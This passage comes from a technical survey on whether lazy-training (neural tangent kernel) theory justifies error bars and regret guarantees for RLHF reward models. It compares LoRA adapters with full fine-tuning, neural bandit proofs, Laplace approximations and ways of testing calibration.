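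Malladi and colleagues say that the theorem explains the success of adapters only where full fine-tuning already shows kernel behaviour. They therefore consider it meaningful only for fine-tuning with a prompt, which excludes a reward model with a new scalar head. The theorem covers gradient descent but not Adam, because Adam's kernel depends on the signs of individual gradient entries and a random projection does not preserve those signs.

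The approximation of the initial kernel follows from algebra alone and holds whether or not training is lazy. It greatly reduces the storage the kernel needs. For rank-8 adapters on 64 square matrices, the gradient of one score with respect to B takes 4.2 megabytes at two bytes per number. Storing these gradients for both responses in 60,000 comparisons takes about 500 gigabytes, compared with 1.9 petabytes for the full gradients. The resulting kernel covers only the adapted matrices.

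The second theorem drops the assumption that A stays near its random start. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, assume that the output is linear in the full weights but let A and B both move freely. For N training examples and K outputs, they prove two results about the rank r:

- Full fine-tuning has a best solution whose rank satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ K·N.
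- If an adapter's rank satisfies r(r + 1)/2 > K·N, its training loss has no spurious local minima, meaning points that trap training although better solutions exist.

The second result is exact only if a small random term is added to the loss. Both results assume that a best solution exists, which a little weight decay guarantees.

For the worked reward model, K is 1, because the loss depends only on the score gap, and N is 60,000. At least one best solution has rank 345 or less, and adapters of rank 346 have no spurious minima. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-346 adapter has 2.8 million weights, about a sixth as many as the full matrix. A rank of 8 meets the condition only for up to 35 comparisons. These ranks are sufficient but may be much higher than necessary. In the diagonal example, rank 1 fits 4,096 targets.

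Jang and colleagues also bound how much higher the trained adapter's loss on new data can be than that of the best linear update. For 60,000 comparisons and a failure probability of 5%, the bound is about 0.12 times the largest gradient norm times the nuclear norm of the best update (the sum of its singular values). The product of these two norms is at least as large as the biggest change in a score gap. If some gap has to change by 2, the bound is at least 0.24, which is not negligible beside the loss of 0.69 from guessing. The bound contains no power of the width, but only because the proof assumes linearity and doesn't have to establish it.

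Their analysis also shows that weight decay acts differently on adapters than on full weights. Penalizing the squared norms of A and B is equivalent to penalizing the nuclear norm of the update. This pulls the weights towards their pretrained values, as the proximity penalty in the bandit proofs does, because a zero update leaves the pretrained model unchanged. Ordinary weight decay on the full weights pulls them towards zero instead.

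Jang and colleagues tested the theorem on a model that is linear by construction, the linear expansion of RoBERTa-base. They trained it on six language tasks with 32 examples each, for which the theorem requires a rank of 11. Adapters and full training converged to the same loss, and lower ranks took longer. To justify the linear assumption, they say that Malladi and colleagues observed that fine-tuning with a prompt stays in the lazy regime, but they acknowledge that this does not hold for every task.

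### Adapters on reward models

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison on reward models in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They attached adapters to every attention matrix of Google's PaLM 2 models and trained less than 0.1% of the large model's weights. The table shows accuracies for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three sizes they trained.

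| Task | Dataset | Full tuning | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | 42,000 comparisons | 76.6% | 76.0% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 75.0% |
| Helpful answers | 349,000 training comparisons | 83.2% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| Summaries | 92,000 comparisons | 78.7% | 77.2% | 79.7% | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| Operating a phone | 13,000 recordings | 93.1% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |

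Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that adapters match full tuning, which is fair for the best adapter on each task. Full tuning was still ahead in 13 of the 16 comparisons, by at most 2.3 points. On harmlessness, accuracy rose by three points from rank 1 to rank 8 and then dropped by four at rank 16, so some of the differences probably come from noise or the choice of learning rate and checkpoint.

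They also report that adapters come closer to full tuning as the model grows. This holds for summaries, where rank-4 adapters trailed full tuning by 2.2 points on the smallest model and led by one point on the largest. On the phone task the pattern reversed, with rank-8 adapters beating full tuning by 2.7 points on the smallest model and trailing by 1.1 on the largest.

The limited information in preference labels can explain near-equal accuracy at rank 1 without laziness. Each comparison's label carries at most one bit, so the labels of 42,000 comparisons carry at most 42,000 bits. Adapters on 64 matrices of width 4,096 have 4.2 million adjustable weights at rank 8 and about 520,000 at rank 1. The labels are too few to use up even a rank-1 adapter's capacity, whether or not the output is linear in the adapter's weights.

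The training settings give some reason to doubt that A stayed near its initial value. On harmlessness, the best learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for full tuning and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for adapters. Each run took 5,000 steps with 128 comparisons per step, which is about 15 passes through the data, compared with one in the published recipes described earlier. If the optimizer behaved like Adam with a constant learning rate and updates of random sign, each entry of A would move by about 0.014 over the run, or 70% of a typical starting size of 0.02. Sidahmed and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which may have come before the end of the run, so the actual movement could be smaller.

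### Where adapters and full fine-tuning part ways

Adapters can fall behind full fine-tuning on tasks that require more learning than preference labels do. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, with datasets of up to about 20 billion tokens. At commonly used ranks, adapters learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The updates from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters.

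A weight update can have a high measured rank even when only some of its directions are useful. Optimizer steps with random signs add noise to every entry of a matrix. In a large square matrix of pure noise, about half of the singular directions are needed to hold 90% of the squared norm, or roughly 2,090 at width 4,096. Such noise could hide a useful rank-8 update and make the combined update look nearly full-rank. Altaf's measurements on Qwen2.5-0.5B fit such a mixture, because the strongest direction stood out from the noise but held only a few percent of the squared norm.

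In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) studied when adapters match full fine-tuning. Adapters matched it on small and medium-sized post-training datasets but did worse once the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Adapters on only the attention matrices did worse than adapters that also covered the other layers, which may partly explain the shortfall in Sidahmed and colleagues' reward-model results. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, similar to the ratios of 10 and 20 that Sidahmed and colleagues found on summaries and harmlessness.

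Adapters and full fine-tuning can also reach equal accuracy through different changes to the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. Adapters introduced new singular vectors with large singular values that were nearly orthogonal to all those in the pretrained matrix, and full fine-tuning did not. The researchers call these vectors intruder dimensions and link them to the loss of earlier abilities.

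A random matrix shows why concentrating an update can have this effect. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with entries of typical size 0.02, a rank-one update produces a new leading singular vector once its norm exceeds about 1.28, or 1.6% of the matrix's Frobenius norm. Noise of the same total size spread over all the entries does not produce one. Pretrained matrices are not random, so the threshold for a real model will differ.

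The theorem of Malladi and colleagues connects these differences to laziness. If adapter training and full fine-tuning were both lazy, with nearly the same kernel and the same amount of training, the two models would give nearly the same output on every input, including inputs unrelated to the task. Large differences between their outputs would mean that at least one of these conditions fails. Such differences are weaker evidence against laziness when the adapters cover only the attention matrices, because the kernels then differ from the start.

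A developer could apply this test to reward models by training one with adapters on all matrices and another with full fine-tuning, from the same starting model and scalar head. Both runs should use plain gradient descent, since the theorem does not cover Adam. The developer would then compare the two models' score gaps on each held-out comparison.

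## Reward models built to meet the premises, and guarantees without laziness

A developer who wants a guarantee can either change the reward model to meet a proof's assumptions or look for a proof that does not assume lazy training.

| Approach | What it restores or avoids | What is still missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the linear expansion | Exact linearity at any width | A reward that the initial gradients can fit | Accuracy on many tasks |
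| Linearize after ordinary training | Laziness during training | A proof that the error bars hold | Gradients for every scored response |
| Explore only in the last layer | A very large uncertainty matrix | A modest width | Hidden layers that barely train |
| Freeze the language model, train the head | Exact linearity, no width condition | A reward linear in the frozen features | Accuracy, if the features fit badly |
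| Analyse feature learning directly | Laziness | Results for text and comparisons | Strong assumptions about the data |
| Bound a general class of functions | Laziness and width | A useful bound for large networks | Far more comparisons |

### Training the linear expansion

If the developer trains the first-order expansion itself, the linearization error is zero at every width and the gradients can't change, so the conditions with T¹⁰ and T¹⁴ disappear. The penalized loss also becomes convex in the weights, so long enough training reaches the minimum that Verma and colleagues assume. The proof still needs a small effective dimension and a weight vector that fits the reward and lies near the initial weights. The regret bound barely improves. For the worked reward model it was 69,000 out of a possible 120,000, and almost none of that came from linearization error.

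Zhou and colleagues tested how linearizing the network affects performance. Their main algorithm, NeuralUCB, trains the full network and recomputes the gradients as the weights change. A variant, NeuralUCB₀, keeps the gradients from the random initial weights and fits a penalized linear regression on them.

Three of the tasks had artificial rewards: 10(a·x)², ‖Ax‖² and cos(3a·x), where a is a random vector and A a random matrix. The inputs had 20 dimensions. The other four tasks came from the classification datasets Covertype, Magic, Statlog and MNIST. Each class was an arm, and a wrong choice carried a penalty of 1. The networks were the small ones described earlier, with widths of 20 and 100.

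The full network (NeuralUCB) had lower regret than the linearized one (NeuralUCB₀). It still did when Zhou and colleagues replaced the uncertainty bonus in both algorithms with occasional random choices, so the gap comes at least partly from better predictions. Lighter tuning of the linearized network can't explain the gap, because on the artificial rewards they searched 108 settings for NeuralUCB₀ and 12 for NeuralUCB.

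The comparison on the real datasets is less fair. To save memory, Zhou and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the uncertainty matrix in those experiments. In NeuralUCB this affects only the bonus, but NeuralUCB₀ also uses the matrix to compute its regression weights, so the approximation may have made its predictions worse too.

A lazy network would have predicted nearly the same rewards as its linear expansion. The gap therefore suggests that networks of width 20 and 100 learned features, although NeuralUCB₀ also used a slightly different random initialization. Two of the artificial rewards depend only on the input's component along a, so a network that can align its hidden units with a has an advantage over one with fixed random features.

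Starting from a pretrained model should narrow the gap, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues recovered most of CLIP's fine-tuned accuracy by training its linear expansion directly. No one appears to have published the same test for a reward model. The kernel matrix for 60,000 comparisons would take up about 14 gigabytes, which is manageable, but computing it requires the gradients of every response. Penalizing weight movement during ordinary fine-tuning takes less computation, but it did not reliably close the gap to the linear model on RoBERTa-base.

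### Linearizing after training

The developer can also train the reward model normally and linearize it afterwards, around the trained weights θ̂. Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, does this for low-rank adapters. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) sets it out, the method treats the adapter weights as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution centred on θ̂ and covariance

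Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

The variance of a score is then J·Σ·Jᵀ, where J is the score's gradient at θ̂. F is the Fisher information, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters in each direction. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, F is the sum of σ′(z)·g·gᵀ, where z is a score gap and g is its gradient.

This is close to the uncertainty bonus of Verma and colleagues. If we replace every slope σ′(z) with its smallest value κ, and the trained gradients with the initial ones, we get their s(x, x′) up to a constant factor.

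The choice between initial and trained gradients can greatly change the standard deviation of the output. In the two-weight network from the first section, with one observation at x = 1, noise variance 1 and λ = 1, the output variance is K/(1 + K), where K is the tangent kernel. From the small start, training raises K from 0.02 to 2.02, so the standard deviation is 0.14 with the initial gradients and 0.82 with the trained ones. From the large start, it is 0.998 with either.

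Laplace-LoRA does not require lazy training, but no regret proof covers it. Suppose the adapters have 4.2 million weights and λ is 1. Since 60,000 comparisons can constrain at most 60,000 directions in weight space, a random draw from the Gaussian lies about 2,000 away from the trained weights, where the linear expansion is unlikely to be accurate. Laplace-LoRA computes its variances from the linear formula and never runs the network at such weights. Testing is needed to show whether those variances match the model's real errors.

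*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the method to a trained Bradley-Terry reward model and lowers the reward of responses whose scores are uncertain. This is meant to limit over-optimization, in which a language model's scores rise without its responses getting better. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) says Bayesian reward models reduce over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, where the developer generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

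Estimating the uncertainty takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the exact covariance is intractable even for adapters alone, so the method needs two layers of approximation. The method also has to compute gradients through the model for every response it scores.

### Exploring only in the last layer

Some bandit algorithms train the whole network but compute uncertainty only for its last layer. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) gave the first regret proof for this design. The hidden layers turn each arm into a vector of d features, which a linear bandit algorithm then uses. Every H rounds, the learner resets the hidden layers to their random initial weights and retrains them on all past data.

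The regret bound has two parts. One grows as √T, as for a linear bandit. The other is proportional to

ℓ·E·T·L³ / m^(1/6)

where E measures how far the network's predictions are from the true rewards, and ℓ limits how much the gradients of two inputs can differ. If ℓ and E stay constant, a width of T³ reduces this part to √T as well. For 60,000 rounds that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ before the depth factors, which is far below the other published conditions.

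The theorem achieves this by prescribing a very small step size, which keeps the hidden layers almost exactly where they started. For a network with the shape of the worked reward model, with every unspecified constant set to 1, the bound on their total movement after one gradient step is about 5 × 10⁻²¹. The hidden layers also output zero at the start, so the features they pass to the last layer have almost no length. Xu and colleagues used a step size of 10⁻⁵ in their experiments, whereas the theorem would allow about 10⁻³⁴ for the Statlog dataset.

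Treating ℓ as constant also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the smallest kernel eigenvalue λ₀ is above zero. That assumption forces the gradients of any two arms to differ by at least about √(2mλ₀), so ℓ has to grow at least as fast as √m. The second part of the bound would then grow with width, as m^(1/3), and no network would be wide enough. Xu and colleagues say that the condition holds if the inputs lie in a benign subspace, and leave closer study to future work.

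In experiments with a width of 2,000, the algorithm had lower regret than NeuralUCB over 15,000 rounds on Statlog, Magic and Covertype. On Statlog it took 783 seconds, compared with 19,028 for NeuralUCB. Xu and colleagues suggest that the diagonal approximation of the uncertainty matrix hurt NeuralUCB's performance.

*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) extends the design to comparisons. With numerical rewards, a formula gives the best last layer directly, and the length of that layer's weight vector stays bounded. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such formula, so from the loss alone Oh and colleagues can show only that the length is at most of order √t after t rounds. They use this rough bound, together with a wide network, to prove that the length stays below a constant, and then repeat the argument with the constant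 bound.

The resulting width condition is T⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸ for 60,000 comparisons, instead of the T¹⁴ of Verma and colleagues. The proof rests on the same assumption about gradients as the earlier one, so the same objection applies. In experiments with a width of 100, the algorithms had lower regret than those of Verma and colleagues on three artificial rewards. Oh and colleagues also report a speedup of about 28 times from using only the last layer's gradients.

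### A frozen language model with a linear head

If the developer freezes the language model, the score v·φ(x) is exactly linear in the head v, because the hidden state φ(x) does not change during training. This holds at any width, whether the frozen weights are random or pretrained. Linear bandit theory applies if the true reward is also linear in φ(x).

The regret bound can be large even when the model is exactly linear. Oh and colleagues cite regret bounds of order d√T for linear dueling bandits, and a lower limit of order √(dT) that no algorithm can beat in general. For a hidden state of d = 4,096 numbers and T = 60,000 comparisons, with constants set to 1, d√T is about a million, which is more than the largest possible regret, and the lower limit is about 16,000. The d√T bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 4.2 million comparisons. A bound based on the effective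 dimension could be much smaller if the hidden states vary mainly along a few directions.

The linearity assumption can also fail. If the best possible head is off by up to 0.05 on each response, a learner using it could still lose up to 0.1 per round, or 6,000 over 60,000 rounds. More comparisons would not reduce the average loss.

A frozen model is convenient for active learning because the matrix used to estimate uncertainty covers only the head's parameters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a Laplace approximation to a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people. The matrix for that head has about 262,000 entries.

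Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* on how much a scoring head can learn by itself. They start from a trained reward model and keep its language model frozen during reinforcement learning. In one comparison run, they update only the scoring head. Their own method also trains an attention module that reads the hidden states of the language model being optimized. The table gives win rates with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and those for the dialogue tasks are adjusted for response length.

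| Task and model | Reward model unchanged | Head updated | Head and attention module updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | 22.7% | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 75.2% | 67.0% | 81.0% |

Updating the head improved results on dialogue but worsened them on summaries, and the pattern was the same with a second algorithm, RLOO. The experiment provides little evidence about learning from people, because the labels came from the reward model itself. Huang and colleagues treated the response it scored highest in each group as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. This violates the assumption in the bandit proofs that preferences are noisy reports of the true reward.

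A workable compromise may be to fine-tune the whole reward model on 30,000 comparisons, freeze everything except the head, and refit the head on another 30,000. The features would be adapted to preferences, and the linear error bars would hold for the second half of the data if the reward is linear in the learned features. Using the same comparisons for both steps would invalidate the error bars, because the features would have adapted to the noise in those labels.

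### A proof in which the features change

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a reward model that is not lazy. The true reward depends on a single hidden direction θ* in the input:

r*(x) = σ*(θ*·x)

Here σ* is a polynomial with an upper limit, the inputs are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the learner sees each reward plus bounded noise. The reward model has one hidden layer of N units.

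Training has two stages. In the first, feature learning, the output weights stay fixed while each hidden unit's direction moves, and examples with higher rewards count exponentially more. In the second, the learner freezes the directions and fits the output weights by penalized regression on new examples. The main feature-learning result is that a constant fraction of the units end up pointing almost exactly along θ*.

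In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has an inner product of about 0.016 with θ*. Turning a unit's weight vector from such a direction to θ* moves it by about 140% of its length, which is far outside any lazy regime.

The number of examples needed depends on the shape of σ*. When σ* is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of building blocks for functions of a Gaussian variable, the lowest degree in the sum determines how strong the initial signal is. If σ*(u) = −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3), the lowest Hermite degree is 4, and ordinary methods need on the order of d³ examples. Weighting by the exponential of the reward mixes in powers of σ*. The square of this σ* contains a degree-2 Hermite part, which lowers the requirement to order d. At d = 4,096, the requirement falls from about 7 × 10¹⁰ examples to 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms.

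Higuchi and colleagues also bound how much true reward a policy loses by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. This bound is closer to what RLHF needs than regret over rounds of comparisons. It includes terms for the choice of policy, a term that falls as 1/N, and a term that falls as the inverse fourth root of the number of examples in the regression stage. Halving the last term takes 16 times as many examples, but the result doesn't require the number of units to scale with a high power of the amount of data.

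The bound gets worse as the policy concentrates on high-scoring responses, which it does more strongly at lower values of a temperature β₂. For a reward with a single quadratic peak, halving β₂ multiplies the 1/N part of the bound by at least about 3.4 and the sampling part by 2.6.

A language model violates nearly every assumption in Higuchi and colleagues' analysis. Its inputs are text, its reward surely depends on more than one direction, and all its layers train together from pretrained weights. The analysis also uses noisy scores as labels, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons. Higuchi and colleagues list other input distributions and several hidden directions as future work. Their theorem also gives no error bar for an individual response, so it could not replace the bonus in a bandit algorithm.

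### Bounds for general function classes

Some bandit results apply to any class of functions, including neural networks. Zhou and colleagues cite an algorithm by Foster and Rakhlin whose regret grows as T^(3/4) without depending on the dimension. At 60,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is about 3,800, compared with 245 for √T.

Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm uses a regression method to predict each arm's reward, and picks an arm less often the further its prediction falls below the best one. It needs no confidence width. Instead of laziness, the proof assumes that the true reward function belongs to the chosen class of functions and that the regression method predicts almost as well as the best function in that class. For a finite class F, the regret is of order √(K·T·log|F|), where K is the number of arms, T the number of rounds and |F| the number of functions in the class.

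A class of networks with 16-bit weights is finite, so this bound holds for a reward model of any width. With two arms, rewards between −1 and 1, and a constant of 1, it falls below the largest possible regret at these numbers of rounds:

| What trains | Number of 16-bit weights | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole language model | 8 billion | 44 billion |
| Rank-1 adapters on 64 matrices | 520,000 | 2.9 million |
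| A linear head | 4,096 | 23,000 |

These figures are for numerical rewards, and the proof would have to be adapted for comparisons. They also come from counting every setting of the weights as a separate function, although many settings behave alike. A smaller class of functions needs fewer rounds, but it is less likely to contain the true reward.

Held-out data give a simpler guarantee for a fixed reward model. If the developer tests the model on 5,000 fresh comparisons, the measured accuracy is within 1.9 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence, regardless of the network or how it was trained. This guarantee covers only the average over comparisons from the same source, so the developer can't use it to tell which scores to distrust.

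### Testing error bars without a proof

A gradient-based error bar can still be useful when its proof does not apply. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainty bonus gave lower regret than random exploration with the same kind of network, at widths the theorem does not cover. This suggests that the bonus picks out informative arms, but it doesn't show that the error bars are the right size, because the multiplier on the bonus was the best of several values tried on each task.

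Testing the size is difficult with preferences because nobody observes the true reward. A developer could ask many people about the same pair, but if 20 people split evenly, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of about 0.45, and reducing that to 0.1 takes about 400 people. Using a separate, larger reward model to generate the labels is cheaper and makes the true rewards known, but the test then covers only rewards that a network can produce.

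Held-out comparisons can test the error bars indirectly. If the reward model predicts a score gap of 2 with certainty, the higher-scoring response should win 88% of the time. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2, that response should win about 78% of the time. Among comparisons with similar predicted gaps, the developer would check whether the win rate falls as the error bars widen. Calibration averaged over all comparisons is not enough, because dividing every score by a constant can fix the average even when the error bars carry no information.

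The gradient-based widths should also do better than simpler measures of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) puts several methods in a common framework, including ensembles of adapters, each with its own head, and dropout, which switches off random units when the model scores a response. Neither of these methods needs a linear expansion. Computing the widths from both the initial and the trained gradients would show how much the departure from laziness matters for estimating uncertainty.

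The hardest test of a reward model's error bars uses the responses that an algorithm selects. In the bandit theorems, the error bars hold for every arm in every round at once, while a calibration test usually checks them on a randomly chosen pair. If 95% error bars are correct for random responses, about three out of 64 candidates will have a true reward outside their bars. Best-of-64 sampling favours candidates whose scores are too high, so the bars could miss the true reward far more than 5% of the time on the responses it keeps.
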